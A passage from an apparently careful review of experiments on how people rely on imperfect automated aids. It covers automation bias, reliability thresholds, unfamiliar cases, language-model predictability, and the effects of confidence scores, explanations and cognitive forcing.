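An invented example shows how much that matters. In 1,000 failures, an 87% system misses 130, and a user who catches 60% of those lets 52 through. A 99.7% system misses three, so even a user who never looks lets only three through. A look at the displays is also worth about 43 times less with the second system, because there is so much less to find. The fall in detection that Bailey and Scerbo measured may therefore have been an overreaction to high reliability, a proportionate response or even too small a response, and detection rates alone cannot settle which. (How people cope with the first failure of a system that has never failed before is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

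### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is relying on an aid's advice or silence instead of checking other information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, called the resulting mistakes errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, the user misses an event because the aid did not announce it. In an error of commission, the user follows the aid's recommendation even though other available information contradicts it.

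Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

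The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

People without the aid did better at monitoring only on the events where the aid failed, although Skitka and colleagues left out this qualification when they summarised the experiment. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The two figures for wrong instructions were calculated from the others.

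| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. The aid was worth having as long as the events it got wrong were no more than about twice as serious as the others, but in a cockpit they might well be more serious than that.

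Whether these students were complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard can't be settled by calculating how often they should have checked the gauges, because the experiment set no penalties for poor steering or a missed gauge. One sign that they checked too little is that their steering was not reliably better than that of the students without an aid. If they had looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on steering, their steering should have improved.

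The second sign is that participants' behaviour did not match their own estimates of the aid's error rate. They thought 18% of its instructions were wrong, but the true figure was 6%, so by their estimate checking was three times as useful as it really was. Yet they obeyed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. However, they gave these estimates after the last flight and may have rated the aid more highly while using it.

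Students who made more errors of both kinds tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. Skitka describes a contradiction, saying that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this seems to come from reading the correlations backwards. Errors correlated negatively with students' estimates of how often the aid failed, so students who trusted the aid less were less likely to be misled by it.

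In a follow-up with 144 students, some flew alone and others flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. Students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%, and pairs did not reliably differ from individuals. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second student in each pair also had to do multiplication problems, which left less attention for the gauges. Having a partner also makes one's own checks less useful, because a check helps only if the partner would have missed the event. If each person leaves the checking to the other, the pair may do no better than one person alone.

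### Attention or choice

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. In their account, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Automation bias involves similar processes, although researchers had usually treated it as a decision-making bias. Both occur in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove complacency.

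This account is compatible with the economic explanation of checking, since checking mostly takes attention. The two differ over what happens when errors have worse consequences. Someone who has chosen to check less should then check more, whereas someone whose attention has drifted to another task may not. Practice does not remove complacency, but this finding fits both explanations, because practice would not remove a sensible habit either. Experimenters could separate the two by setting a penalty for each kind of error and then raising it, to see whether checking increases by as much as is worthwhile.

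### The 70% crossover

If a busy user cannot check an aid properly, a poor enough aid might be worse than none. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis is the usual source for how unreliable an aid must be for this to happen. They collected 35 data points from 20 studies and related the aid's reliability to the change in performance compared with working unaided. Performance improved steadily as reliability rose, and the fitted line crossed zero at about 70%, below which people did worse with an aid than without one.

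They also found that reliability had a stronger effect when workload was high. A hypothetical example shows why this may happen. Suppose a user catches 80% of the errors in the answers she checks, and she checks 90% of answers when she has time but only 20% when she is busy. If the aid's reliability falls from 95% to 60%, the share of answers with uncorrected errors rises from 1.4% to 11.2% when she has time. When she is busy, it rises from 4.2% to 33.6%, which is three times the increase.

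The 70% figure is much less certain than its frequent use suggests. Onnasch and colleagues give its 95% confidence interval as 65% to 75%. But in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with stricter methods and 12 studies, and found a crossover of 65% with a 95% interval of 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between the benefit of an aid and its hit rate, its false alarm rate or the share of its alarms that were correct.

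They wanted a standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The software's reliability was above the interval when they counted many pairs of aircraft for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the interval when they counted none. Any alarm for rare events has this problem. An aid with 60 hits, 20 misses and 20 false alarms is 60% reliable, but adding 100 harmless cases that it would never have confused with a threat raises that to 80%.

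Experiments since then have put the crossover elsewhere or not found one. *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks* reports a test in which people identified types of vehicle. An aid that was right 90% of the time made them faster and reduced the workload they reported, and one that was right 70% of the time also helped. An aid that was right half the time seemed to hamper them slightly, though this could have been chance. The estimated crossover was about 55%. Participants appeared to use the aid in an all-or-none way that saved time without raising their overall accuracy.

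Onnasch and colleagues tested alarms that never sounded falsely but missed some failures. Sixty-five engineering and transport students handled three tasks at once in a flight simulation, and in four of the five groups an alarm helped them watch the engine gauges. The alarm signaled 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of failures, depending on the group. All four groups did better on the gauges than the group without an alarm, and the group with the 94% alarm did best. But students with the 69% alarm put more effort into watching the gauges and did relatively worse on one of the other tasks.

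That 69% is a hit rate, the share of failures the alarm announced, while Wickens and Dixon's figure is the share of all answers that are right. A user loses nothing by obeying an alarm that is never false, so even one with a low hit rate should help her find failures. The harm came from how she responded when the alarm was silent, and it affected a different task, so an experiment that measured only performance on the gauges would not have detected it.

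A fixed crossover also makes little theoretical sense, because an aid's value depends on how well its user would do alone. An aid that is 70% accurate could greatly help someone who is right 55% of the time but be almost useless to someone who is right 99% of the time. A user who could ignore a bad aid completely, without losing any time or attention, would never do worse with it than without it. When people do worse with an aid, it must be distracting them or taking up their time, or they must be giving it too much weight.

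### Quiet and busy moments in the same flight

Workload often changes while someone is using an aid. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared quiet and busy moments in the same simulated drone flights and recorded where the pilots looked. The 39 student pilots flew the drone to a series of targets, inspected each with a camera, searched the ground for small camouflaged objects along the way, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds, some while the pilot was just flying and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

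One group of pilots had no alarm for failures, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated 60% reliable. One of these alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it mostly made. The last column of the table gives the share of time pilots spent looking at the gauges during quiet periods.

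| Alarm | Failures detected, quiet | Failures detected, busy | Response time, busy | Time looking at gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 11.5 s | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 4.8 s | 5.7% |
| Mostly false alarms | 100% | 42% | 23.3 s | 11.3% |
| Mostly misses | 100% | 58% | 14.8 s | 18.6% |

In quiet moments, pilots caught every failure whatever alarm they had, and they responded faster with any of the alarms than with none. In busy moments, however, pilots with either imperfect alarm caught far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. A designer could not have predicted this from the quiet-moment results, so an aid's performance in calm conditions can be a very poor guide to what will happen under load.

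The pilots' eye movements help explain the damage. When an alarm sounded during a busy moment, pilots whose alarm was perfect or whose alarm's errors were mostly misses looked at the gauges after four to five seconds. Pilots whose alarm often sounded falsely took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, then examined them for about seven more before responding. By then most of the 30 seconds had gone. They may have been right to finish inspecting the target first, since their main task was to fly to the targets and report on them, and their performance on it hardly suffered. However, at least two thirds of the alarms they put off were genuine.

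Pilots whose alarm erred mostly by missing failures made a different mistake. They looked at the gauges more often than pilots with no alarm, when they should have looked less often. Their alarm still announced seven failures in ten, so a look while it was silent was only about a third as likely to reveal a failure as a look by a pilot with no alarm. Looking too often is the opposite of complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard, and it didn't help these pilots detect more failures. They also found only 61% of the camouflaged objects during quiet periods, compared with 89% for pilots with no alarm, although with groups of about ten, such a difference could have been due to chance.

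False alarms harmed failure detection more than misses did, but misses seemed to harm the search more. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) recommends accepting more false alarms because systems prone to misses appeared harmful. In the experiment behind that advice, an alerting system that made four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. A designer choosing between the two kinds of error therefore needs to know which of the user's tasks matters more and how often each error will occur.

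### Does load make people use aids more?

Wickens and Dixon took the stronger effect of reliability under high workload as a sign that busy people depend more on their aids. Other studies support this. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, cites an experiment by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) in which people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1996) found that people used an aid more when its information was harder to verify, regardless of how reliable that information was.

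Yet in Pearson's own experiment, students who reported a higher workload trusted the automation less. The 126 students chose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map recommended one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. The researchers did not vary the workload but asked about it after the single decision, using a questionnaire whose items correlated poorly with one another. Workload may not have caused the distrust, because students who found the map confusing may have both distrusted it and found the task hard.

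Lower trust does not have to mean less use. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, varied both trust and workload in a simulated military command post. People who trusted the system more used it more, but the results suggested that a high workload weakened this link. A busy person may go along with an aid she distrusts because she has no time to do the work herself.

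The effect of workload also depends on the type of aid. An alarm gives advice without being asked, so load makes the advice harder to check but no harder to get. Other aids require the user to switch them on, enter data or read an explanation, and load makes these steps harder too. Pearson and colleagues mention Kirlik's (1993) argument that an aid can, and sometimes should, go unused because using it takes more effort than it saves. Load can therefore increase reliance on an alarm while making people less willing to consult a program that needs their input.

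In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) studied aids that people could choose whether to use. In the first of three experiments, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. They used the aid about as much in the harder version as in the easier one, but the harder version had not made them less confident in their own ability. In the second experiment, participants identified hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels.

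The third experiment used the same ships to compare the task's actual difficulty with how hard people thought it was. Perceived workload affected their use of the aid, as did changes in how much they trusted it relative to themselves. People may therefore keep doing a task by hand after it has become too hard for them, if they haven't noticed the change or still feel sure of their own answers. An aid that helps only on request depends on busy users noticing that they need help.

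## Experiments on unfamiliar cases and first failures

An aid's record is an average over past cases. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that this record becomes an unreliable guide when new cases differ from past ones. Suppose an aid is right on 95% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of cases are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 93%. If their share rises to 30%, its accuracy falls to 83%, although the aid has not changed. The user may not notice the drop, because the aid's answers look the same as before.

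A user who learned every outcome could find the drop by counting errors. She would need about 60 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If she counted unfamiliar cases instead, about 14 cases would be enough to tell a 30% share of unfamiliar cases from a 5% share, and she would not have to wait for outcomes. But she can do this only if she knows which cases are unfamiliar to the aid.

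That skill improves accuracy only slightly until the mix of cases changes. Suppose the user is right 75% of the time on her own, on familiar and unfamiliar cases alike. If she accepts the aid's advice on familiar cases and decides the unfamiliar ones herself, she is right 94% of the time under the old mix, one percentage point more than if she always accepted the advice. Under the new mix, she is right 89% of the time, six points more than if she always accepted it.

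Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that users who never learn the outcomes may judge an aid by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. Those cases are probably mostly familiar ones, and the aid still does well on them.

### The first failure after faultless service

A short faultless record may be luck, and it doesn't show the user what a failure looks like. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two kinds of first failure. Participants ran a simulated process control system, some with an aid that helped them diagnose faults. While it worked, the aid made diagnosis faster, easier and more accurate. After several trials of perfect advice, it disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Losing the aid made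 diagnosis slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

A likely reason is that a user who gets no diagnosis knows she has to work out the fault herself, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. The result may not apply to alarms, because a missing alarm looks the same as normal operation and so also gives the user no cue.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes similar experiments by Bahner and colleagues (2008), in which participants looked after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. An aid diagnosed each fault, and participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. These rates differ too much to predict how many people would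 do so elsewhere.

Most participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly. Only a minority of those who had looked at all the necessary readings followed it. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, checked less. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected users more than a run of good advice did. They also concluded that incomplete checking does not explain every error. Some users seemed to see contradictory readings but discount them, and others seemed to look at the readings without taking them in.

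### Flight plans for weather the software did not model

Users who know about an aid's weakness may still not think of it in time. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this by having 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, reroute simulated flights around bad weather. Ten drew their own routes on a map while a computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer to propose a route, and the last ten received a proposal automatically. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, which no experienced pilot would do.

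The computer's proposals helped when errors in the forecast mattered little. In one case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose a southern detour that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots with automatic proposals took the better northern route.

In another case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's automatic proposal was a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this path, compared with three of the ten who could ask for proposals and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, chance could easily produce such a difference.

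The pilots reasoned aloud, and their reasoning is better evidence than these counts. Nine of the ten with automatic proposals explored different kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not accepting the proposal blindly. Several worked out a safer western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end. They then chose the computer's route without considering that the storms beside it might move or grow. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

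An easier case suggests why the pilots overlooked something they knew. The ten pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the flight turned past the storm. Six of them then stayed further north than the computer's route, in case the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get proposals from the computer, 18 took its route, most of them after seeing nothing wrong with it on a national map. All these routes were reasonable. Layton and colleagues admit they had not expected the difference, even though they had designed the case and knew about the flaw in the software.

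*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which covers 27 flight dispatchers and 30 pilots, concludes that an early recommendation affects how people assess the situation as well as which plan they choose. But people can also plan poorly without a recommendation. In the Cheyenne case, one pilot who drew his own route flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route required.

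### Changing the cases on purpose

Programs that learn from examples usually do worse on cases unlike those examples. Most experiments on AI advice don't show this, because researchers randomly split one set of cases, training the program on one part and testing it on the rest. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) added unfamiliar cases in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. For example, a program might learn from older defendants and then judge younger ones.

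The researchers recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In two of them, participants predicted misconduct such as reoffending from defendants' records, using the ICPSR dataset in one task and COMPAS in the other. In the third, participants inferred a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of the program and of participants working without it.

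| Task | People, familiar | Program, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Program, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People with the program's help never reliably beat the program alone. On familiar cases, they did worse than it in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they roughly matched it in the two defendant tasks and still did worse with the biographies. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but in the defendant tasks this was mainly because the program did worse on those cases, where neither it nor the participants did much better than chance.

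It is doubtful that participants noticed the change. In the defendant tasks, they agreed with the program about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases, and Liu and colleagues suggest that participants recognised the program was more likely to be wrong. But in both tasks agreement also fell among participants who never saw the program's predictions and so could not have been reacting to them. In the COMPAS task, the drop was not statistically reliable in two of the three groups that did see predictions as they decided. A simpler explanation is that people and the program judge unusual defendants less similarly than ordinary ones.

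If so, the human contribution could grow without anyone noticing anything. On familiar ICPSR cases, participants agreed with the program's wrong predictions about as often as with its right ones. Combined with the accuracies in the table, this implies that people working alone were right on only about a fifth of the cases the program got wrong, so they could do little to correct its errors. On unfamiliar cases, several groups agreed with right predictions more often than with wrong ones. This made their judgement a better complement to the program's, but it was too inaccurate to improve the results much.

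With the biographies, participants agreed with the program slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar biographies were too short for people to feel confident. Yet participants without help were more accurate on these biographies than on the familiar ones. If the suggestion is right, people's confidence was a poor guide to when they needed the program.

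In the more recent *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust a program's numerical predictions. Unusual cases needed larger adjustments than ordinary ones, but participants who saw both kinds adjusted them too similarly. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

Suppose the right adjustment is 2 on ordinary cases and 10 on unusual ones. A user who sees equal numbers of both and always adjusts by 6 is off by 4 every time. Her adjustment is well calibrated on average, but she does not discriminate between the two kinds of case.

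A warning on unusual cases reduced the participants' distance from the best prediction by about a third. In an online study of health programs, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that people also trusted a result less when a score marked the case as unfamiliar. People can evidently use this information when they have it, so at least part of their difficulty is recognising unfamiliar cases for themselves.

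### Uncertainty from chance and from missing knowledge

An aid may be uncertain about an unfamiliar case because it lacks knowledge, and just as uncertain about a familiar one because the outcome depends on chance. Users should respond differently to these two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a program's estimate of the typical price for a certain kind of house is off by about $10,000 and a buyer's own estimate by about $20,000. If their errors are independent, she should give the program's estimate 80% of the weight. If prices become more erratic, both estimates become worse forecasts of the actual sale price, but by the same amount, so the weight should stay at 80%. If instead the program's error grows to $40,000 because it has data on few such houses, its weight should fall to 20%.

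In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make this distinction. In their first experiment, 80 participants estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI program, and could then revise their estimates. Half learned that the width of the range reflected randomness in prices, and half that it reflected gaps in the program's knowledge. The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the middle of the range, as a share of the distance between the two.

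Participants moved less as the range widened. The decline was about one and a half times as steep when the program lacked knowledge, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper's conclusion nevertheless presents the difference as a finding.

A second experiment did not support it. Another 80 people took part, and some saw separate ratings, from very low to very high, for the two sources of uncertainty. When both ratings were very low, these participants moved an average of 88% of the way towards the program's estimate. When both were very high, they moved 18% of the way, and in at least half of the responses they ignored the advice completely. Reliance did not differ reliably between the two sources at any level.

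Holstein and colleagues did not examine whether this reliance was appropriate. Ignoring the explanation did no harm in the first experiment, because for a given width of range the program's estimates were equally far off whichever explanation participants had read. Ignoring it might do harm with a real program. Someone who discounts advice equally for both reasons will give too little weight to a well-informed program in an erratic market, or too much to a poorly informed one.

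Participants also revised their estimates much less when their first estimate already lay inside the program's range. A wider range is more likely to include any given guess, so a program that reports high uncertainty can leave users feeling that it has confirmed their opinion.

### Predicting where a language model will fail

Pilots understood why a forecast might be wrong, even if they did not always think of it. Users of language models, programs that answer questions and produce text on almost any subject, often lack this understanding. They have to guess from a few answers what else the model can do.

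Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 sets of test problems. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Wrong answers changed expectations more often than right ones did. Seeing the model answer a simple question correctly had little effect on people's expectations about hard ones, but seeing it answer a simple question wrongly made them doubt it on hard ones too.

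These inferences are sensible when made about a person, but they can fail for a language model. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about saving and spending but then got a basic sum wrong. It also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

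A more capable model can therefore mislead its users more. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user has 100 questions in each of the three subjects. She sees that the first model is limited and gives it only the arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. She assumes that the second can do any mathematics and gives it all 300 questions, of which it gets 200 right. The second model is less accurate on the questions she gives it, but she gets 100 more right answers. Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the 100 wrong answers do.

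The researchers then compared eight language models, using a statistical model of people's expectations. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, matched those expectations best of the eight. It matched them worst when a wrong answer was so harmful that a user would need to be 99% sure the model was right. But the scores at that level were close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best match.

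The scores also adjust for how many errors each model makes, so they don't show that people would accept more wrong answers from GPT-4. Suppose one model is wrong on 10 of 100 questions and its users trust 62% of those wrong answers, while another is wrong on 50 and its users trust 61% of those. The first model's users accept about 6 wrong answers and the second's about 30, even though the second model fits its users' expectations slightly better. All the models are now several generations old, and newer ones may fail on different questions.

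A user who cannot predict an aid's limits can still test for them. If the aid is right on 95% of questions of most kinds but only 55% of one kind, six questions of that kind with known answers give her a better than 80% chance of finding the weakness. For a kind the aid handles well, she has about a 3% risk of wrongly suspecting a weakness. Testing 20 kinds would take only 120 questions. Deciding what counts as a kind is harder, because two questions that look alike to her, such as the football puzzles, may be quite different for the model.

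## Tests of confidence displays, explanations, prompts and training

Users can find some of an aid's weak points by testing it themselves, but most will depend on the help its designers provide. Designers have tried training users, reporting the aid's confidence in each answer, explaining the answer, and making users think before they see it. Confidence scores and explanations are meant to improve discrimination, and training can also improve calibration. Prompts to think first are meant for users who could find an error but do not make the effort to look.

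### Confidence scores for skin images and puzzles

An aid's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, the answers it marks as 80% certain are right 80% of the time. An aid that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its scores do not help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To be useful, scores also have to be higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong.

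Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared ways of presenting confidence scores. Fifty people without training in skin cancer diagnosis looked at 15 skin images, three of which showed cancer. They judged each image before and after seeing a program's answer, which was right for 12 of the images. One group saw no score, a second saw the program's raw score as a percentage, and a third saw a percentage corrected to match the program's record. The last group saw the corrected score as a frequency: of 100 similar images, the program would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

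When the program gave a different answer from people's first one, only those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch if its confidence was higher. Frequencies also seemed to reduce false reassurance. When the program gave the same wrong answer as they had, people who saw no score became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw frequencies became slightly less confident.

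Yet no display made people less likely to switch to wrong advice. They switched 44% of the time with no score and 57% with frequencies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all groups, people were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the program, while the program alone was right 80% of the time.

The confidence scores could hardly have helped participants reject the program's wrong advice. The program's raw confidence on its three errors was 94%, 82% and 64%. Most participants had already made the same mistake as the program on the 64% image, so they had no right answer to give up. The other two images therefore accounted for 80 of the 86 times that wrong advice contradicted a participant, and anyone who trusted high scores would have accepted the advice on those images.

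The frequency format may have worked because it made drops in confidence look larger, rather than because it used frequencies. Its last number is roughly the confidence score multiplied by itself, so a drop in confidence from 95% to 72% lowers that number from about 90 to about 51. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the result needs repeating.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated aid that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The label was a good guide on eight puzzles, where right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice low confidence, and misleading on seven. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with a good label, but only 2 points after advice with a misleading one. They were more likely to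 abandon a right answer for wrong advice if the advice was labelled high confidence, and they usually kept a wrong answer if the right advice was labelled low confidence.

Calibration is a property of a whole set of scores, not of the individual labels that Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, and users could not tell from a single label whether it was a good one. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was a good guide only eight times, barely better than chance. The experiment is strong evidence that people follow stated confidence even when it is almost worthless and nobody has told them so. It does not establish that a well-calibrated aid would raise accuracy by 20 points. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

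### Why a better display may not improve decisions

In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) again used the blue and orange dots and the 93% accurate aid. In three experiments, they presented the strength of the aid's evidence as a raw number, as odds, as a confidence rating, in words, or in words combined with a spatial display. People performed about equally well with every format, but still far below the ideal.

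These results conflict less than they seem to. People in the skin and puzzle experiments changed their behaviour in response to stated confidence. Bartlett and McCarley measured whether any such change improved overall performance, which also depends on how much room there is to improve. Their aid was so accurate that even the best conceivable display could have added only about a point and a half of accuracy over perfect use of the aid's yes-or-no answers. People lost far more than that by giving those answers too little weight.

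An experiment with 131 students allows estimates of how far people adjust and how much they could gain. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked them to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the aid's advice was also labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned in training that the labels meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time, which matched its actual accuracy.

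Students who saw these labels accepted 91% of the right advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. They rejected 64% of the wrong advice when the aid was highly confident and 74% when it was somewhat confident. They also decided faster when the aid was highly confident. But overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels.

The contingent criterion model suggests why. For students with this level of sensitivity, the ideal criterion was about 0.2 below neutral (leaning towards the aid's answer) when the aid was somewhat confident and about 1.2 below neutral when it was highly confident. Their average criteria were 0.23 and 0.53 below, so they gave the less confident advice about the right weight and the more confident advice much too little. But even perfect use of the labels would have raised accuracy by less than two percentage points over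 perfect use of the same aid without them, and an experiment of this size could easily miss such a gain.

If people respond too weakly to an aid's confidence, a designer could exaggerate it to compensate. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that an aid could sometimes improve people's accuracy by appearing more confident than was warranted. But exaggeration also makes confident errors more persuasive, and users who discover it will have good reason to ignore the confidence scores.

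People can also overreact when an aid reports low confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw up-to-date information about an aid's confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, some of which was right. When there are only two options, advice that is 60% likely to be right is still better than its opposite, unless the user has her own evidence against it.

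### Explanations and the cost of checking

In the law school test experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations brought no improvement and seemed to make people more willing to accept wrong answers. This is the best-known evidence against the hope that explanations improve discrimination by letting users see where an aid's reasoning went wrong.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that this happens because people form a general opinion of the aid's competence instead of making the effort to evaluate every explanation, and take the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence. That sign is unreliable if the program explains its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Only the content of an explanation can then reveal an error, so a user who does not examine it becomes more confident without learning whether the answer is right.

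Defenders of explanations reply that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) cites research in which people did not engage with explanations that took more thought than the task itself. This fits the earlier example, in which a busy user was right to skip a check that was worth 4 but involved a loss of 6. An explanation that halved the loss would make the check worthwhile, while one that took a long time to read would make it even less worthwhile.

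For half of their missions, students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study had explanations that made the aid's advice easy to check. Graphs showed the scores the aid had calculated for each vehicle, with symbols for the conditions it had factored in, such as rain. If the aid had not factored in the rain, the symbol was missing, so a student could spot the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

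With the graphs, students accepted 91% of the right advice, up from 86%, and rejected 73% of the wrong advice, almost unchanged from 72%. They also decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload. The graphs must have helped students tell right advice from wrong, because if they had only made the aid seem more competent, students would have accepted more wrong advice too.

These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 86.5% with the graphs and 82.5% without them. Students would have scored 75% by always accepting the advice, and they had scored about 83% on their own during practice. The aid therefore seems to have improved their accuracy only with the graphs, although after practice they might have scored higher than 83% on their own.

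Even with the graphs, students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, although the evidence against it was on the screen. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues that the paper cites, a display that showed more of an aid's reasoning made people accept more wrong advice and left them less able to tell it from correct advice.

### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people would examine explanations more carefully if the program interrupted their usual routine, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated aid identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

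Some participants saw the aid's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note when the aid was uncertain. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs gave similar results. The table combines them and shows results for picking the right ingredient.

| | No aid | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
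|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers where the aid was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled how often people answered correctly when the aid was wrong, but it did not reliably change overall accuracy. Based on the figures, people's accuracy when the aid was right appears to have fallen from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

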